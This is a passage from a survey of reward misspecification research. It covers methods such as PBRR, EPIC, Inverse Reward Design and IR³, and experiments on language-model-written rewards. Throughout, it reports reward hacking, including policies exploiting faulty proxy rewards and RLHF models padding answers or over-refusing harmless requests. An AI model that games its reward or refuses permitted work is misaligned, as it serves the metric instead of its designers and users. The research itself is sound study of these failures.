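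Something similar happened in the tomato task. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed the last two terms, g raised the reward along the path the reference policy took. The new policies followed that path and ignored the tomatoes on the other side of the grid.

This preference suits a proxy that is too optimistic, in that it never gives a transition less than its true reward. It works less well if the proxy undervalues the best behaviour. Suppose the second of the four options, which the proxy gives 1 point, is really the best. After the first correction, the policy takes the fourth option and the reference takes the third. The judge prefers the fourth, and the proxy also gives it more reward, so PBRR makes no further repairs. The reward is still misspecified, even though every comparison now favours the trained policy.

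To make the method less dependent on optimism, the researchers reduce λ₁ and λ₂ as the number of pairs in D⁺ grows. They also tested it with proxies that were too pessimistic. In the tomato task, PBRR still came close to the optimum with a proxy that penalised some of the tomatoes, but it needed more comparisons. A traffic reward with its speed term removed took only one round to repair.

### Four tasks with known faults

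The main experiments use four tasks from earlier research on reward hacking:

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns, so restrictions stay high when infections are low | Imitates real government strategies | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
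| Highway traffic | Rewards average speed, so vehicles block the on-ramp | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving | 361 |
| Tomato watering | Gives reward for visiting the sprinkler | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared PBRR with five alternatives. One kept the original proxy but penalised the policy for straying from the reference policy. Two learned a reward from scratch from preferences, one with such a penalty and one without. The last two were Residual Reward Modeling with and without the penalty. A policy trained on the true reward provided an upper bound.

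After two corrections, PBRR did substantially better than all five on every task except traffic, where it matched one of the methods that learn from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat all of them on every task, and its policies always outperformed the reference policy. Some of the others eventually caught up, but their performance tended to rise and fall between rounds, so a designer without the true reward wouldn't know when to stop.

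The original averages came from three runs. When the researchers added six more, PBRR was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round on three of the tasks. On the traffic task, its advantage over all the alternatives wasn't significant. No alternative significantly beat PBRR on any task once the comparisons had begun.

The researchers used the true reward to tune the penalty in the methods that had one, which should have helped PBRR's competitors. But they also chose learning rates and network sizes, including PBRR's, using rollouts from a policy trained on the true reward, which a designer couldn't do.

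Both parts of the method contributed. With the standard loss alone, PBRR was less stable and scored lower on average. The two versions of Residual Reward Modeling were still less efficient than PBRR when given the three-term loss, except on traffic.

New policies trained from scratch on the repaired traffic, insulin and pandemic rewards also performed close to the optimum. Longer training improved the pandemic policy further, but it eventually made the insulin policy worse. The comparisons had covered only behaviour from shorter training, so the judge never evaluated the behaviour that came later. The paper advises training a new policy for about as long as the policies used in the repair were trained.

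PBRR also has a modest theoretical guarantee. Under strong assumptions, including a judge who never makes a mistake, once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it must be at least as good as the reference policy. This means little if the reference policy is poor, but PBRR performed about as well with a randomly initialised one, so the guarantee doesn't explain most of its success. PBRR failed to reach near-optimal performance on the tomato task with a random neural network as the proxy, so the designer's proxy has to contain some information about the goal.

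### A judge who is right on average

In these experiments, a program compared the rollouts in place of people. It sampled each preference using the true reward r, choosing τ₁ over τ₂ with probability σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)), where r(τ) is the rollout's true return. The program is therefore more likely to choose the better rollout, and it makes most of its mistakes when the two are nearly equal. Simulating preferences this way is common practice, and asking experts for thousands of them would have been too expensive. The experiments therefore test whether PBRR can repair a reward when the judge is right on average.

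A real judge might have less work than the table suggests, because the 6,241 comparisons per round in the pandemic task involve only 158 separate rollouts. A person could perhaps score or rank those rollouts instead of comparing every pair. But each rollout is a run of 192 lockdown decisions, and people could reasonably disagree about which run went better.

The researchers also made the simulated judge less reliable in the tomato task. A small increase in noise had no effect on PBRR's performance, but doubling the noise setting made it worse. With the doubled setting, the judge correctly ranked a pair only 75% of the time if it had previously ranked that pair correctly 90% of the time.

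Noise of this kind has no consistent direction, so the noise test doesn't measure the risk that people repeatedly make the same mistake, such as when persuasive text misleads them. If they do, more comparisons would train g to make it too.

Even good judgements can lead to a bad reward. In the tomato task, one of the methods that learn from scratch had collected 1,800 preferences, many of which showed that visiting more tomato squares was better. It learned to reward every moment spent on a tomato square, although the true reward counts only the first visit to each, so the resulting policy stood on one tomato. The judge's preferences were correct, but they fitted both rewards. PBRR did not make this mistake, probably because its proxy already contained information about what counts as watering.

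### A fixed test for game levels

A fixed test replaces the person with a program. Baek and colleagues use one in PCGRLLM to check whether the player meets the monsters that a story requires. For each key in a finished level, the program searches outwards from the player, tile by tile, for the shortest route to the key, and then finds a route from the key to the door. It discards the key if either route is missing or if the player would pick up another key on the way. It then records which types of monster lie within two tiles of the remaining routes. (Two other stories, about treasure behind a door, have a separate fitness function.)

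The path-finding test doesn't depend on the language model's assessment of the level. To test how much that matters, Baek and colleagues had the model score ten levels at a time from 0 to 1 and used its scores to choose which reward to revise. Feedback raised the tree version's score from 0.001 to 0.163 with the path-finding test, but that score fell from 0.261 to 0.050 when the model's own scores were used.

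The contrast is probably exaggerated. The first reward in each run comes before any choice between rewards, so the large difference in starting scores must have a cause other than the judge, such as chance. The final scores are a fairer comparison, and they still favour the fixed test, by 0.163 to 0.050 for the tree and 0.142 to 0.069 for the graph. The path-finding test presumably also produced those final scores, which would give an advantage to the search it had guided.

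A fixed test can still be ambiguous. Suppose the story requires a bat, and the player meets a bat and a scorpion. The printed formula counts only the required monsters, so this level scores 1.0, but the paper's text gives it 0.67. That figure fits a stricter formula in an earlier version of the paper. That formula awards a third of a point for each of the three monster types that is correctly present or absent.

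The choice of formula can change which reward scores higher. Suppose one reward produces playable levels, half with a bat and half with no monsters, while another puts all three monsters in every level. Under the printed formula, the first reward scores 0.5 and the second 1.0. Under the stricter formula, they score 0.83 and 0.33. The tree search would revise a different reward depending on which formula the program used. The stricter formula is also odd, since a playable level with no monsters scores 0.67, the same as a level with a bat and a scorpion.

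One published result suggests that the experiments used the stricter formula. In one setting for the bat story, the average score over five runs was 0.333, with no variation between runs. A level with all three monsters gets exactly this score if the extra ones count against it. Under the printed formula, each level could score only 0 or 1, so this result would require exactly a third of the levels to pass in every run. The stricter formula also fits the prompt's instruction to minimise other monsters.

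The story has another ambiguity. It requires the player to meet a bat to pick up the key, but the program counts monsters on the way to the key and from there to the door. A bat beside the door therefore satisfies the test even if the player reaches the key without meeting anything.

A fixed test is still useful because its rules are written down, so someone can find these problems by reading the rules and then correct the program. It is much harder to find out why a language model scored a level at 0.7 rather than 0.4. But although the test is independent of the model that writes the reward, it still depends on how its author interpreted the story.

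### Why not train on the test?

If a designer has a program that correctly recognises good levels, they don't seem to need a language model to write a reward, because the policy could train on the program's score.

The usual reply is that the score would be too sparse, because random edits rarely produce a level that passes. Discounting weakens the signal further. At Baek and colleagues' rate, a point awarded for the finished level is worth about 0.0004 at the first of the 768 edits.

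The designer could run the test after every edit and reward any improvement, which would help if the score rose gradually. But the path-finding test finds no encounters until a route connects the player, a key and the door, so many useful edits would receive no reward. The test would also have to run 50 million times during training, instead of 30 times to score a finished policy.

Running a program to check outputs during training may be practical for a small grid. Khalifa and colleagues trained their Sokoban editor on a reward that relied on a puzzle-solving program. Baek and colleagues didn't train a policy on their path-finding test, so their results can't show whether a reward written by a language model does better than the simpler alternative of training directly on such a test.

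The reply about cost is much stronger when the test is a long simulation or a person, since nobody can judge 50 million edits. PBRR gets around this by turning a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons into a correction that a computer can apply at every step. But the policy then trains on an estimate of the judge's preferences, and that estimate can have its own faults, as it did in the insulin task.

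Another reason to keep a test out of training, even if it takes little compute, is that the policy could learn to exploit the test's faults. The path-finding score counts a bat sealed behind a wall beside the route as well as one the player can reach, so a policy trained on it would not learn to prefer the reachable bat. Using the score only to choose among six rewards puts much less optimisation pressure on that fault, but some remains because the search still favours whatever scores well. In Baek and colleagues' main experiments, the same test guides the tree and graph searches and supplies the final scores, so a level that exploits the test would count as an improvement at both stages. The designer would need a second test, or would have to look at the levels, to catch it.

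## The case for examining the reward itself

A second test, or a look at the levels, would still judge the reward by one trained policy's behaviour. Some researchers object to this, however good the judge is. A good output shows that the reward worked with one learner in one environment, but a reward the designer would have rejected might have produced the same output.

Gleave and colleagues give an example in which a user prefers state A to B, and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent goes to A, so every rollout looks right. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice. Three states can be ranked in six ways, and watching the agent go to A rules out only the four rankings that don't put A first. With ten states, 362,880 rankings would remain.

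No judge could find this fault in the rollouts, because it has no effect on them. (A policy can also pursue the wrong goal in a new environment after training on a correct reward, which is a separate problem called goal misgeneralisation.)

### Different rewards, same behaviour

A reward is identifiable if the available evidence determines it. Behaviour alone never does this completely. Doubling every reward, for instance, changes nothing about which policy is best. A less obvious example is potential-based shaping, which designers use to speed up learning by rewarding progress. It adds the following term to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

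F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, and the potential Φ gives each state a number of the designer's choosing.

Suppose a robot starts in a hall. It can take a spare battery there for 6 points, or go through a corridor to a charger for 10 points. Either one ends the run. γ is 0.9, and the potential is 2 in the hall, 8 in the corridor and 0 once the run is over.

| Move | Original reward | Shaping term | New reward |
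|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to corridor | 0 | 0.9 × 8 − 2 = 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Corridor to charger | 10 | 0 − 8 = −8 | 2 |
| Hall to spare battery | 6 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 4 |

Under the original reward, the charger is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the battery 6. Under the new one, the charger is worth 5.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 7 and the battery 4. Both values fall by 2, the potential of the hall, so the charger is still better by 3. Yet someone who read the new reward might think the designer cared more about the corridor than the charger.

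The potentials of the states in between cancel in the same way on any route, so over T steps the discounted shaping terms add up to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). The first part approaches zero in a long run, and the second depends only on where the robot starts.

Without the subtraction, the robot would get 5.2 points each time it entered the corridor, and it could collect about 27 points by going back and forth forever, compared with 14.2 for going to the charger. With the full shaping term, going back and forth earns −2.

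Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount. Gleave and colleagues explain that any other added term changes those policies for some reward and some environment. A judge who can't tell a shaped reward from an unshaped one is therefore no worse at checking for misspecification. Shaping doesn't change π̂, but it can change π_t, the policy that a limited training run produces.

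Other differences are harmless only while the environment stays the same. *STARC* describes one that doesn't change how policies rank in a given environment. Suppose a robot presses a lift button and is equally likely to arrive at either of two floors. A reward of 4 on each floor has the same average as 8 on the first and 0 on the second, so switching between them doesn't change any policy's expected return. But if the lift starts going to the second floor nine times out of ten, the first reward still averages 4 and the second averages 0.8. Only this kind of difference, shaping and scaling preserve the full ranking of policies in a fixed environment.

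The reward that ranks A, C, B matches the user's ranking only on the best state. That is enough for a studio that will always use the same editor on the same grid, but it is risky for anyone who plans to change the environment.

### Rewards fitted to one learner

The learning algorithm can change too. Knox and colleagues asked autonomous-driving researchers how they had designed their rewards. For all eight publications where the researchers described the process, they had adjusted a weighted sum of terms by trial and error until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. In 2021, Knox and colleagues knew of no research on the consequences of designing rewards this way.

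Booth and colleagues, in the gridworld study described earlier, looked for such consequences and found that designers can overfit a reward to the algorithm they are using. One reward worked far better with DDQN than with A2C, although its optimal policy was right, at least in the easier layouts. A designer who had only A2C would start editing it anyway and keep any edit that helped A2C. The edited reward might be easier for A2C to learn from but express the goal less well. A designer who started with DDQN would have no reason to make the same edits.

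The random seed of a training run can change the apparent effect of a reward. *LocusRL* (Luan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to play Connect Four with and without an extra reward for individual moves. Across seven seeds, adding this reward changed the win rate by between −17 and +17 percentage points, with an average close to zero. A designer who ran only one seed could have concluded that the extra reward helped a lot, hurt a lot or made no difference.

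The training code had also changed what the reward did. According to its description, training should have made moves from games with poor results less likely. The logs showed that the code instead gave those moves a smaller but still positive weight, so the model learned to imitate them less strongly rather than avoid them. This would not have been visible in the games or the reward, so examining the reward does not replace checking how the training code uses it.

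### The written reward as evidence

It seems unwise to take a reward literally outside the one environment where it has been tested. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalise this idea in Inverse Reward Design, which treats the written reward as evidence about the true one.

In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests the reward on a map with only dirt and grass. After deployment the robot encounters lava, which her reward doesn't penalise because she never thought of it. A robot that optimises the reward as written may drive straight through the lava.

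The method describes a trajectory ξ by its features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on each terrain, and gives each feature a weight. Let w\* be the true weights, w̃ the weights the designer wrote, and M̃ the training environment. The likelihood of writing w̃ is

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β E[w\*ᵀφ(ξ)]),

where the average is over trajectories that the robot would follow in M̃ if it pursued w̃. In words, designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. The number β sets how reliably they do so. Bayes' rule then combines this likelihood with a prior to give a probability for each possible set of true weights.

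Suppose the written reward takes the robot over eight squares of dirt to the target. The true value of that route is the target's weight plus eight times the weight of dirt. The route crosses no lava, and no reward could have sent the robot over lava on that map, so the true weight of lava could be −50 or +50 without making the written reward any less likely. The route crosses no grass either, but the designer's choice is still informative about grass, because other rewards would have sent the robot over it and she didn't write one of those.

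The robot then plans cautiously by sampling several sets of weights that fit the evidence and, at each step, using whichever set gives the lowest reward. One sample might put lava at −50, so the robot goes around it. Rewards have to be measured against a reference point, because changing which features count as zero could change the robot's choice. In a preliminary comparison, the average features of the training behaviour worked best as that reference.

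Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on maps with 5% lava, though the training map had none. In the simpler versions, where the robot could identify lava as a separate terrain, it reliably avoided it. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and received 50 numbers describing each square, but it still avoided lava more often than a robot that took the reward literally. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier with categories only for dirt, grass and target, since the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

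One drawback of the method is that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. It also can't recover a true reward that its features can't express. The likelihood assumes that the written reward works reasonably well in training, but more than half of Booth and colleagues' participants wrote rewards that failed in at least one layout of a small gridworld. A low β allows for more mistakes, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that these are random. Rating each condition without considering how rewards accumulate is a systematic mistake.

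A designer using a feedback loop should record which features varied during training. If every level in a game had the player and the door in opposite corners, the designer could not tell from those levels whether the reward works for other positions.

### Comparing rewards without training a policy

If the designer has a trusted reward to compare against, training is unnecessary. Gleave and colleagues' method, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), calculates a distance between two rewards. Comparing the raw numbers would be misleading, because scaling and shaping can make equivalent rewards look very different. EPIC therefore starts by converting each reward to a canonical form:

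C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently from distributions the researcher chooses. The first term in the brackets cancels the potential of s′, the second cancels the potential of s, and the third removes any constant.

As a check, take a reward that consists only of shaping. There are two states, "far" with potential 0 and "near" with potential 10, and γ is 0.9. Moving from far to near earns 9, moving back earns −10, staying near earns −1 and staying far earns 0. If both states are equally likely, the average reward on leaving near is −5.5, the average on leaving far is 4.5, and the overall average is −0.5. The canonical reward for moving from far to near is

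9 + 0.9 × (−5.5) − 4.5 − 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0.

The other three moves also come out at 0, so the shaping has disappeared.

EPIC then samples transitions from a coverage distribution and finds the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits how much worse the best policy under one reward can do when scored by the other. The limit is

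16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the reward used for scoring. K is large if the best policies often make transitions that the coverage distribution rarely includes. This matters for the level editor. If few sampled edits seal off a key, a reward that ignores walls can be very close to one that doesn't, even though the difference decides whether anyone can finish the level.

The guarantee can be very weak. With ten states, four actions and uniform coverage, K could be as high as 400. If γ is 0.99, the limit on the loss is then 640,000 times the product of the distance and the size of the reward. The loss can't exceed 200 times the largest reward, so if all the rewards are of similar size, the guarantee helps only when the distance is below about 0.0003. Gleave and colleagues report that EPIC distances predicted how well training turned out in their experiments, so the measure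 may be useful even when the guarantee is weak.

Later researchers disagree about whether EPIC should ignore the environment's dynamics. Ignoring them lets the comparison cover environments that don't exist yet. But because EPIC draws S and S′ independently, it evaluates rewards on impossible transitions, such as a single edit that replaces an entire level. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward is inaccurate on such transitions because it has no training data for them. *STARC* uses the environment's dynamics and provides stronger guarantees, which cover any pair of policies instead of only the optimal ones. However, its distances apply to one environment and have to be recalculated if the environment changes.

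All these methods compare two rewards, and a designer usually has only one. Gleave and colleagues note that the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods and trusting large groups more, because several methods produced similar rewards. This works only if the methods produce different errors. For example, sixteen rewards written by the same language model could form a large group because none of them accounts for walls.

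Distances between successive versions of a reward can be useful even without a reference reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used EPIC to study why later rounds of a feedback loop bring smaller gains. It suggests that the gains shrink because language models mostly reweight existing terms and rarely change the reward's structure. EPIC can show that a revision barely changed the reward, but without a reference it can't show whether the change was an improvement.

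### Working back from a language model's outputs

With language models, there may be no reward code to examine. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers and then train the language model to score well under it. An outside auditor may have only the language model's outputs. Two recent projects try to infer the reward from those outputs.

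Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a range of possible rewards instead of a single one. They trained language models to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the known true reward. For each prompt, they then collected one continuation from the trained model, o⁺, and one from the model before this training, o⁻. The inferred reward is a weighted sum θᵀφ(o) of features taken from a language model. The probability that o⁺ is preferred to o⁻ is

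σ(αθᵀ[φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)]),

where α is a fixed constant and σ is the same S-shaped function as in PBRR. The method starts with a broad distribution over the weights θ and updates it in five rounds, each with new pairs. If many different weights still fit at the end, the outputs haven't settled what the reward is.

With a 1-billion-parameter model, the average inferred reward ranked 75% of pairs correctly after five rounds and 76% after one. But a single round left a much wider range of possible weights and more uncertainty about individual texts. So accuracy alone was not a good measure of how well the evidence had identified the reward.

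Bou and colleagues trained new policies on inferred rewards from different rounds. The policy trained on the first round's reward avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Policies trained on rewards from later rounds wrote coherent text and were about as non-toxic as a policy trained on the true reward. This supports the idea that narrowing the range of candidate rewards is useful. However, the researchers had to train another policy and examine its outputs to find out what was wrong with the first reward.

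A narrow range doesn't prove that the reward is right. The method models the reward as a weighted sum of fixed features, and if the true reward has another form, more data can narrow the range around a wrong answer. The reported measure of narrowing adds up changes over all the weights, so many small changes can produce a large total.

Bou and colleagues tested whether uncertainty could warn of unfamiliar inputs by adding irrelevant keywords to some prompts. The variance of the inferred reward separated the affected outputs from the rest with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A toxicity classifier that used only the outputs scored 0.55 to 0.58. That classifier was an easy baseline to beat because it wasn't designed to detect keywords, so its score is weak evidence of how well a careful reader of the outputs would do.

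Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to find out which parts of an inferred reward encourage reward hacking. They show a neural network one response from the trained model and four from the earlier model, all to the same prompt x. The network learns a reward R that picks out the trained model's response, τ_i, with probability

exp R(x, τ_i) / Σ_j exp R(x, τ_j).

Adding 10 to the reward of all five responses doesn't change how they compare. Like the ambiguity from shaping, this one is harmless because the model only has to choose among responses to the prompt it was given.

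Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction on five reward models whose scores they could look up. The rank correlation between the inferred and actual rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. They also trained new policies on the inferred rewards. GPT-4 chose the new policies' answers over the originals' 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The inferred rewards were therefore good enough to reproduce most of the behaviour, including any reward hacking.

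Next, a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each response with only a few active features, separates the inferred reward into a sum of features. Beigi and colleagues flag a feature if it adds to the reward on known examples of hacking and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal. For a reward that favoured long answers, they found 22 such features, including ones for repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists.

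In one experiment, retraining with a penalty on the flagged features reduced the gap between the proxy reward and the true reward from 1.86 to 0.41. In another, it reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly. InfoRM, an earlier method from other researchers, was the best of the alternatives, with a gap of 1.08 and a 14.5% refusal rate on harmless requests.

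The main limitation is that the diagnosis needs about 100 to 500 responses that someone has already identified as hacking, so it explains and repairs a known problem but is poorly suited to finding a new one. Both projects also infer the reward from outputs, so they can't determine how it treats situations those outputs don't cover. They recover the objective that explains the model's behaviour, and a person still has to compare it with what the designers intended.

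### The reply from those who inspect outputs

People who prefer to inspect outputs can point out that most of these methods need something designers lack. EPIC needs a reference reward, Inverse Reward Design needs suitable features, and *IR³* needs examples of hacking. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) replaces the reference reward with people's preferences between behaviours, but warns that the result may be misleading if people misstate their preferences. This still requires someone to judge behaviour, although they can do so before training.

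Even when a reference reward is available, it is often faulty. HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, includes rewards that researchers use to score policies. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling, and human raters judged all 9 unnatural. Scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned comparable amounts. A candidate reward with an EPIC distance of zero from one of these references would encourage the same behaviour.

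Connect Four suits direct examination better, because a program can work out whether a move lets the opponent win on the next turn. Luan and colleagues checked 9,954 scores that a language model had given to moves against a reference. About 80% agreed with it in direction, but 556 of 3,444 avoidable mistakes had received positive scores. The researchers found these specific faults without training a policy. They also found errors in their original reference, which they corrected by listing every possible reply. Few design goals are precise enough for anyone to check a reference that way.

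A reward can also point in roughly the right direction and still not help. In a separate experiment, Luan and colleagues added rewards for good moves, based on hand-written rules. The win rate was 57.2% with a reward only for the result of the game, 46.7% with the added reward and 2.8% with the added reward's sign reversed. The rules weren't perfect and there were only three training seeds, but someone who had read the rules would probably have expected an improvement, and the designer had to train a policy to find out that there wasn't one.

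Learned rewards are even harder to examine, because a neural network has no line of code for walls or politeness. The inferred features in *IR³* have readable labels, but GPT-4o wrote those labels after reading the text that activated each feature most strongly. Examining the reward this way therefore still depends on a model's interpretation of outputs, which may be wrong.

People who inspect outputs can answer the objection about new environments by training or testing policies in several of them. In Gleave and colleagues' example, removing A once would expose the wrong ranking of B and C, but it is hard to know what to remove. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) presents a method for choosing the designer's next environment. It led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or picking those that looked difficult. In one useful environment, the autonomous vehicle crashed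 on a nearly empty road with two other cars. The designer was a program that knew the true reward, so the experiments show that well-chosen environments help, but not how well a person would revise the reward after seeing the crash.

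## Whether feedback from outputs repairs the reward

A feedback loop can improve results just by trying several rewards, so an experiment has to compare it with a system that makes the same number of attempts without feedback. The experiment also has to rule out other causes of bad results, such as too little training. Few experiments do both, and their results are mixed.

### Six attempts against one

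Baek and colleagues tested their level-design system, PCGRLLM, on four stories with five runs each. In two of the stories, the player must meet a bat, or a bat and a scorpion, on the way to the key. In the third, a key opens a door with treasure behind it, and in the fourth, a bat holds the key. They compared the full system with versions that lacked self-alignment (adjusting the reward using a random agent), feedback on finished levels, or both. With GPT-4o writing the rewards, the normalised mean scores over the four stories were:

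| Search | Neither | Self-alignment only | Feedback only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.010 | 0.162 | 0.099 | 0.281 |
| Tree | 0.001 | 0.157 | 0.162 | 0.353 |
| Graph | 0.053 | 0.009 | 0.135 | 0.420 |

The full system had the highest mean with every search method, and it was always significantly better than a reward with no refinement. The comparison with self-alignment alone is more relevant, because the two systems differ only in the feedback. The full system was significantly better than self-alignment alone with graph search (p = 0.006), but not with tree (p = 0.142) or chain (p = 0.348).

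The one significant result depends on a very low starting point. The self-alignment score equals the score of the full system's first reward for chain and graph search, and is within 0.003 of it for tree search. The self-alignment version therefore appears to be the full system stopped after its first reward, so the test compares the first reward with the sixth. Chain, tree and graph search also work the same way until there is an earlier reward to revise, so the scores 0.162, 0.157 and 0.009 are three results from one procedure, and graph search happened to get the lowest. Its final score was only 0.067 higher than tree search's.

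The averages also hide large differences between stories. Much of the gain under graph search came from the treasure story, where the score rose from 0 to 0.873. On the bat story, the full system never scored above 0.144. Tree search did better there with feedback alone (0.309), but results varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance.

### Unequal starting points

A second experiment is closer to a fair test, because every version gets six attempts. In one version, the model receives no feedback between attempts. In another, it receives generic advice, such as to make small changes to the parameters, that has nothing to do with the levels. The third is the normal system, with feedback about specific problems in the levels. The scores for the first and sixth rewards were:

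| Search | No feedback | Generic feedback | Specific feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.293 → 0.309 | 0.344 → 0.365 | 0.162 → 0.284 |
| Tree | 0.268 → 0.250 | 0.235 → 0.232 | 0.160 → 0.360 |
| Graph | 0.367 → 0.272 | 0.289 → 0.385 | 0.009 → 0.423 |

Specific feedback has by far the largest gains, but it also has the lowest starting score in every row. The model writes the first reward before it gets any feedback, so the feedback can't explain the lower starting scores. Baek and colleagues set the model's sampling temperature to 0, which should have made the first attempts more alike, and they don't explain why those attempts differ so much.

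A run that starts badly has more room to improve. The score for graph search with specific feedback rose from 0.009 to 0.327 after one revision. But the other two graph versions scored about 0.327 on their first attempt, so writing a new reward from scratch might have helped just as much.

The final scores are a better basis for comparison. They average 0.356 with specific feedback, 0.327 with generic feedback and 0.277 with none across the three search methods. This order is expected if information from the levels helps, but the differences are small compared with the standard deviations, which range from 0.17 to 0.33.

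Specific feedback ranked last under chain search, which is the purest test of the model's diagnosis because it doesn't use the path-finding scores.

The evidence from a second model, the open-weight Llama 3.2 90B, is stronger. The full system scored significantly higher than self-alignment alone under chain search (0.598 versus 0.242) and graph search (0.513 versus 0.302). It also scored higher under tree search (0.466 versus 0.303), but not significantly. The three starting points were similar this time, so one unlucky start can't explain the gains. But if the self-alignment score is again just the first attempt, the comparison still can't separate the benefit of feedback from that of five more tries.

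The Llama results for the bat story were also disappointing. The full system scored 0.293 under chain search, against 0.273 with self-alignment alone, and did worse than self-alignment alone under the other two search methods.

### What human-written rewards reveal

Baek and colleagues also tested rewards written by people. These averaged 0.422, almost the same as the full system with GPT-4o and graph search, but the human-written rewards and the system did well on different stories. The table reports GPT-4o's best result from the three search methods, which slightly overstates its performance.

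| Story | Human-written reward | Full system, best search |
|---|---|---|
| Bat | 1.000 | 0.144 |
| Bat and scorpion | 0.369 | 0.249 |
| Treasure behind the door | 0.007 | 0.873 |
| Bat holds the key | 0.033 | 0.573 |

A human-written reward scored 1.000 on the bat story, so the level editor can make suitable levels and the training algorithm can learn to make them. GPT-4o's low score on that story must come mainly from its rewards, which six rounds of feedback did not repair. In the treasure story, the human-written reward was the problem. In the bat and scorpion story, neither the human-written reward nor GPT-4o's did well, but Llama's scored 0.651, so a better reward was possible there too.

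A designer can use the same reasoning without knowing the true reward. If one reward produces good results with a given editor and training budget, and a second reward fails under the same conditions, the second reward is probably the cause of the failure. The method doesn't help when every reward the designer tries fails.

Baek and colleagues suggest that people are better at balancing several conditions, while language models are better at writing rewards for spatial layout. They propose that models write a first version and people refine it. Four stories are too few to establish this, but the results do show that people and models can have similar averages without being interchangeable.

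### One large batch or several rounds

A more direct way to test feedback is to fix the total number of rewards and vary how many the model writes before it gets any results. Ma and colleagues ran an early version of this test when they compared two Eureka rounds with one large batch. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* runs it with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten simulated robot-arm tasks. The settings range from Eureka writing 16 rewards at once with no feedback to Eureka writing one reward and revising it 15 times.

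The arrangement made little difference on seven of the ten tasks. Most of these were easy enough that almost any arrangement solved them, which left little for feedback to improve. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), the single batch did worst and more rounds did better.

The advantage of feedback disappeared when the single batch had 80 rewards instead of 16. Its success rate was 0.01 higher than that of five rounds of 16 with feedback, and 0.04 higher on the three hardest tasks, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Feedback may therefore reduce the number of attempts needed without improving the best result that a large enough batch can reach. That is still useful when each attempt requires training a policy.

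Researchers also disagree about what the feedback should contain. Ma and colleagues' original ablation of Eureka, described earlier, suggested that the model needs the value of each reward term as well as the fitness. But when *A Bird's-Eye View* tested 30 design choices on nine tasks, adding feedback on individual reward terms had no clear benefit. Only four choices did:

- evaluating the policy from the point in training when it earned the most reward
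- summarising the feedback
- using task success to choose between rewards
- letting the model see the last four turns of the conversation

The two results may differ because the newer model can work out from the code what GPT-4 had to be told, but the tasks and training methods also changed. *MLREF* (2026) offers some evidence that the model matters. On three robot tasks, its full system did best or nearly best, and replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o hurt performance more than removing the step in which the model reflects on its results.

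### Better policies without a closer reward

A loop may produce better policies without bringing its reward closer to the one the designer would have wanted. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used the EPIC distance described earlier to compare rewards from four loops with the rewards supplied with each task. Over five rounds on the ten robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of loop and task, and rose significantly in 10. Rewards closer to the supplied ones didn't produce noticeably better policies.

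The results were more varied on four simulated movement tasks. CARD's rewards moved closer by an average of 0.10, mainly because they had started far away on two tasks. Eureka's moved away by 0.06.

This means that a rising score isn't a reliable sign that the loop is recovering the intended reward. The revisions didn't necessarily make the rewards worse, though. The supplied rewards have faults of their own, and two quite different rewards can lead to the same good policy. The measurement also used states that a competent policy visits, so it would miss a revision that closed off an exploit elsewhere.

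### Feedback made of numbers

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* has the most thorough controls, although its language model doesn't inspect outputs directly. The researchers mostly used MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In DoorKey, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. KeyCorridor is a similar task set along a corridor. The environment's own reward is sparse, coming only at the finish.

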